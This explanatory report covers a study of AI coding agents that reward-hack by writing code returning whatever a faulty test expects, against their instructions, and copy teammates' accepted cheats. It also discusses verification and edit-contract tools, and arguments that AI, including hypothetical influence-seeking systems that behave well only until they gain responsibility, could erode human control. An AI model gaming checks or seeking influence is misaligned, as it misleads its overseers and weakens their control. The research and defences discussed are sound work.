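In a November 2026 Harvard Business School study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (not the Vaid of the hospital simulations) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to examine how a forbidden shortcut spreads. The shortcut was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

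Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to work around a test, for instance by writing code that returned whatever the test expected, and told them to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' earlier code. Software accepted any code that passed every visible test, so it accepted the forbidden workarounds and rejected correct solutions.

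The table shows how often agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model cheated in different situations. The figures come from several experiments whose conditions differed.

| What the agent could see | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

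The 94% figure depends heavily on the model. In a later experiment, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an example and 86% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases and never cheated. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a company can't assume that one supplier's agents are always safe.

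In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything, so they had no teammate's example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who could see that they were in a team but weren't given the sentence.

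Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not prevent it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code (34%) cheated too. That is far below 94% but far above the 4% among agents that saw only honest work. One explanation is that acceptance works as permission, and agents often mentioned it in their written reasoning. Another is that even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code keeps failing. If the second is right, an institution should remove rejected work from view as well as marking it rejected, a remedy that Vaid proposes but has not tested.

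Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and the system no longer marked anything as accepted. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds if honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so one cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat. Both problems were programming tasks with a faulty test, and it is unknown how often cheating would start to spread this way in a working office.

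Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in a team of six and no warning, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One message about the faulty test cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of other agents. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

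### Why a proof checker stops errors from building up

Errors need not build up over a long task if something outside the agent tests each step before later steps rely on it. The clearest example is in mathematics, where such tests are needed because some proofs run to thousands of pages.

A single false step can invalidate a proof, so an agent with even a low error rate should almost never complete a very long proof correctly without help. A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. When the checker rejects a step, the agent can try again, so later steps don't build on the error.

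Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The agent retries any step that fails a check, and correct steps always pass.

| Share of wrong steps that the check misses | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| All of them (no check) | 0.004% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% |
| None | 100% |

With a perfect check, the agent is certain to complete the task instead of almost certain to fail, and it needs only about 1,010 attempts on average, ten more than without the check. Even a check that misses one wrong step in ten greatly improves its chances, assuming the missed errors are scattered at random. If the check has the same blind spot as the agent, it may miss the agent's most common mistakes.

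The check must also test the right thing. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people must still make sure the theorem they gave it means what they intended. In Vaid's experiments, the software applied its rule every time, but one of the tests was wrong, so the software spread the error instead of stopping it. Robodebt had a similar weakness, because the department tested each declaration against an average that was wrong.

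### Checking office work

Most office work has nothing like a proof checker. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriHarness* that programs can be run against tests, while checking a report may mean tracing each claim to its source, recalculating figures and interpreting requirements spread over several files.

Having the same model repeat a task is a weak way to catch its errors. Zhang and his co-authors had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, but at least one attempt had the right answer in 74% of cases. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of where to look for errors, but a majority vote is a poor way to choose the right answer.

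The tool VeriHarness has the model run two separate checks on several attempts at the same task. The first compares the answers that differ between attempts with the source files. The second looks for evidence against the answers that the attempts share. Suppose two drafts report revenue of 100 million dollars and a third reports 120 million. The first check finds that the 100 million came from an outdated report. The second finds that the figure should be in euros, an error that comparing the drafts would not reveal because all three contain it.

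On five sets of office and programming tasks, the tool's average score was higher than that of a single attempt, by 6.4 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the work and by 6.2 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. A model given the same files but not the two-part procedure achieved about half of the improvement in choosing the best attempt. The tool's improvement is modest and expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at one task cost nearly $40 before any checking.

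An unreliable check can also do harm. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested an added verification step called Jev on spreadsheet tasks. It raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60% to 66%, but made the other five models worse. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, fell from 88% to 81%. In one case, Jev rejected a spreadsheet because some cells were empty, though they were meant to be.

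The same check can help the small model and hurt the strong one. Suppose it causes a model to change 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones and fix 30% of its wrong answers. Over 100 tasks, the small model loses 6 of its 60 correct answers and fixes 12 of its 40 wrong ones, so its score rises from 60 to 66. The strong model loses about 9 of its 88 correct answers and fixes about 4 of its 12 wrong ones, so its score falls from 88 to about 83. At these rates, the check helps only models that are right less than 75% of the time. An office that keeps an old verification step after upgrading its model may be making the new model less accurate.

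Fixed limits on what an agent may change avoid some of this uncertainty. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into a contract before editing begins. The contract lists the files and the maximum number of lines the agent may change, and the passages that must survive. It applies to only one version of the document, so an agent can't overwrite a colleague's newer work with an old copy. Ordinary software enforces the contract, and the agent can't loosen it halfway through.

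The researchers planted faults, such as unauthorised changes, in 900 test runs. No faults got through in the 360 runs with contracts, and the agents completed 84% to 89% of those tasks. Two methods without contracts let through 132 and 120 faults in 180 runs each. Git, a widely used program for merging versions of a file, combined the changes without reporting a conflict in 176 of 180 runs but let through 123 faults. It checks whether edits overlap but doesn't check whether anyone authorised them.

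The tests covered only small edits to documents in LaTeX, a format for scientific papers. A limit on changed lines would be little use for the tasks that did the most damage in DELEGATE-52, such as splitting a ledger, because these change almost every part of a file. Chen and colleagues also say that a contract doesn't test whether the new content is true. For a ledger, an office could add its own check that the number of entries and the total stay the same. This would catch a lost payment, but not one the agent filed under the wrong expense.

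An office can also measure how reliable its agents are before depending on them. Laban suggests that companies copy the DELEGATE-52 method with their own files. They would need a set of reversible edits, a program that reads the documents and a way to score how similar they are. Since undoing an edit should restore the original document, the office gets cases with known answers without paying experts to write them. The method works for paperwork but not for the decisions in earlier sections, because refusing a benefit or rejecting an applicant has no reverse edit that would reveal whether the decision was right.

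## Could small misalignments add up to a loss of human control?

Each failure described so far happened in one institution or one kind of task. Several researchers argue that AI could permanently harm a whole society through many ordinary errors, without any single dramatic failure. Nobody can test this claim directly because it concerns the long-run future, but it rests on premises about institutions, and the earlier cases are relevant to several of them.

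### Three versions of the argument

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out an early version of this argument in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly, but helps far less with other goals. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Companies, police forces and legislatures would therefore become very good at raising profits, reducing complaints and appearing to solve problems. Eventually a police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

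In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as doing so earns them more responsibility. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, one automated system's failure causes others to fail, and people can't recover control. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. This part requires AI with dangerous aims, whereas the first requires only proxies and institutions that reward them.

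In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI has dangerous aims. Governments and economies serve people, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need those workers, and people's votes and purchases have less influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such scenarios, describes the expected result as people losing their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI-generated material transforming culture, and an efficient bureaucracy run by AI governing without democratic participation. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. In Robodebt, for example, a system that obeyed its department perfectly could have collected the false debts even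 faster.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two paths to human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. On the "decisive" path, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" path, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. Her example of the accumulative path is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media and surveillance have eroded trust. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with crises at home can't cooperate. Because the attack is itself enormous, the scenario better explains why a weakened society might not recover than how small errors alone could ruin one.

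*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people have what they need.

Together, these accounts depend on five premises:

1. Institutions use AI to pursue imperfect proxies for what people want.
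2. Competition pushes institutions to adopt it anyway.
3. Correction depends on people who can notice errors and have the leverage to force a change.
4. Adoption weakens people's ability to do both.
5. Errors in different institutions reinforce one another.

Someone who accepts only the first three should expect more cases like Robodebt, but not a permanent loss of control.

### Pursuing the wrong target more effectively

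The hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness shows that a proxy can mislead an institution for years. Christiano expects the harm to grow as systems get better at pursuing the proxy. A system that at first can raise a company's profits only by selling things people want may also find ways to manipulate customers and regulators as it becomes more capable.

People can replace bad proxies, as the hospital score's manufacturer did in its trial version. Christiano agrees that such repairs will work for a time, but he expects the systems eventually to become too complex for people to repair. Institutions would then hand the repairs to AI as well, and judge that AI by another measurable target.

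Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This gap is close to Christiano's distinction, but Kapoor and colleagues use it to question forecasts of explosive progress. It could also support his worry if institutions automate open-ended work before AI can do it well, since those institutions would improve mainly at the parts they can measure.

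### How strong is the pressure to adopt?

In the hiring model with two firms, each firm can gain by adopting software that leaves both worse off. Christiano expects the same among countries. He writes that some may slow down, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Kapoor and colleagues answer that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that in high-stakes fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Jedlička adds that countries will move at different speeds. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's government keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of control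 is unlikely.

Public agencies also face less competition than firms or armies. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model without losing anything to a rival city. But tight budgets can create similar pressure, as the savings promised from Robodebt did. Adoption can also be fast where the stakes are high. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, spread rapidly.

### Who can still force a correction?

Robodebt ended because a court case showed it had no legal basis, and HMRC stopped its child benefit checks after thousands of parents rang. In both cases, people outside noticed an error and could put pressure on the institution.

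Automation can make errors harder to notice by removing the staff who know how a case should look. It can also weaken people's leverage over institutions. A department that depends on its employees has to worry that they will object, resign or speak to a journalist. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so. As a rough comparison, many states that live on oil revenue are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change.

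Robodebt is also evidence against the premise that people's leverage depends on their work. Many of its victims were unemployed and had little economic power, yet they won because the law gave them rights. Pensioners also have leverage without working, because they can vote and sue. A defender of the premise could reply that these rights were effective only because human lawyers, judges and journalists took up the cases, and that AI may replace some of them too.

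Jedlička mainly objects that the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. According to Jedlička, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that limits it.

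Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path does include temporary recoveries. But in her argument, resistance makes things worse because governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit's team expects AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt.

The historical evidence is mixed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. His critique is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline quietly and steadily, but not a reason to expect a good outcome.

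### Do errors add up or cancel?

Kulveit's team argues that companies can use economic power to influence regulation and then use the favourable rules to gain more economic power. Kasirzadeh describes error cascades between automated systems.

But errors in different places can also offset each other. Under the shared-error formula, if 100 institutions each drift from what the public wants by a typical 10 points, their average drift is typically about 1 point when the errors are independent. It is about 5 points when the errors correlate at 0.25, perhaps because the institutions use similar models. Even when errors cancel on average, a person wrongly refused a benefit is not helped when another agency wrongly grants one to someone else.

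A simple calculation shows how correction and reinforcement interact. Let institutions add one unit of new error each year. They correct a share c of the existing error, while the existing error causes further error elsewhere equal to a share g of itself. Then:

next year's error = (1 − c + g) × this year's error + 1

The error settles at 1/(c − g) if c is larger than g, and otherwise grows without limit. The table starts from zero error and keeps g at 10%.

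| Share corrected each year | Error after 5 years | Error after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 50 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 209 |

New errors arrive at the same rate in every row, so a society could lose control because it became less able to correct errors, even if its AI systems got no worse. The last three rows look similar after five years, so an early count of errors would be little help in telling which path a society was on. The share of errors it corrects would be more informative.

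### Biases that return through training text

Language models could also pass errors from one generation to the next. People publish text that models wrote, and companies train later models on it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that this makes biases stronger with each new model. Their evidence, discussed in the section on hiring, includes many biases that have grown in later models.

How much a bias would grow depends largely on how much human writing remains in the training data. Suppose every model exaggerates the average bias in its training text by 20%, and the first model learns only from human text, whose average bias is set at 1.

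| Training text for each later model | Bias of the 5th model | Bias of the 10th model | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2.5 | 6.2 | Grows without limit |
| 10% human, 90% from the previous model | 2.2 | 3.9 | Grows without limit |
| 50% human, 50% from the previous model | 1.5 | 1.5 | Settles at 1.5 |
| 90% human, 10% from the previous model | 1.2 | 1.2 | Settles at 1.2 |
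| All earlier text, plus an equal-sized batch from each new model | 1.5 | 1.7 | Grows without limit, but very slowly |

With a fixed mixture, the bias levels off if people write more than a sixth of the text. This assumes that their own writing doesn't change. In the experiments on human review, people took on up to about a fifth of an algorithm's bias. If writers did the same, the bias in the half-and-half mixture would level off at about 2.1 instead of 1.5.

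Experiments on mixing human and synthetic text support the same conclusion. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare material and get steadily worse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this decline depends on discarding the old data. When they added each model's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the errors stayed within limits. Both studies measured general output quality, not social bias, so they don't rule out slow growth of a bias that every model exaggerates.

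The hiring audits in which models favoured women or Black candidates are also evidence against a simple upward trend, and so is the finding that newer models defer less to others' views. Developers can also filter their training text, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research in which models preferred text written by models to text written by people. If companies use models to select training data, that preference could reduce the share written by people.

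Biases can therefore compound, but nobody has shown that recycled text is making them compound in commercial models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register of biases, measured with the same tests on every model. They also want companies to keep old models and give researchers access to versions from successive stages of training, which would help separate the effects of recycled text from other causes.

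### Can institutions adapt in time?

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about institutions, which they see as a source of stability that needs serious reform. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could make clinical trials faster, while others debate whether superintelligent AI will cure nearly all diseases quickly or trials will still take years. They also want society to rely less on aligning models and more on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

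*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) similarly observes that people and organisations resist, adapt and repurpose technologies, often in ways the designers did not intend. Markets can also help, since suppliers have reason to fix faults that their customers notice. Epic did eventually replace its sepsis model. But a rejected job applicant or a wrongly accused claimant is not the supplier's customer, so market pressure is weakest for many of the people whom automated decisions harm.

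*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit's team, guesses that the outcomes they describe are ten times less likely than catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It gives no calculation for the figure but makes two substantial arguments.

The first objection is that a gradual danger leaves time to respond. Society will understand the problem much better once it begins, the argument goes, and could use powerful AI to help unless that AI is severely misaligned. HMRC's quick retreat fits this view, but Robodebt fits it less well, because the government understood the problem and continued for almost three years. Time also helps only if people keep the power to act, and Kulveit's team expects them to lose it.

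The second is that handing decisions to AI may be good. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Amsterdam's biased caseworkers show that human decisions are not automatically fairer. But an AI aligned with an agency may not be aligned with the public. A handover is also much safer if people can reverse it when they find they have misjudged the AI.

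### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides expect AI to cause errors, job losses and protests in the next few years, so none of these can settle the argument. The following measurements would be more informative:

| What to measure | If people are losing control | If institutions are adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first public evidence of a serious error to its correction | Grows as institutions automate more | Stays the same or falls |
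| Official results compared with independent ones, such as recorded complaints and surveys of the public | Move further apart | Stay close together |
| Staff performance in trial periods without AI | Falls until they can't do the work | Remains adequate |
| Countries that restrict AI | Fall behind and drop their restrictions | Keep up, or keep their restrictions anyway |
| Governments that depend less on taxing wages | Respond less to voters | Respond as before |
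| Scores on the same bias tests for successive models | Worsen as the share of model-written text rises | Level off or improve |

Correction times cover only discovered errors, but an institution could find some of the others by checking a random sample of decisions every year. It could also run trial periods without AI to test directly whether a handover is still reversible.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows which early signs would show that society is near a critical threshold. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure specific benefits and harms, so people on both sides could use much of the same data.

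A fall in reported failures would be hard to interpret. It could mean that institutions had learned to correct their errors, or that fewer people could detect them. Christiano adds a third possibility, that a society good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to serve as a warning before a failure it can't reverse.
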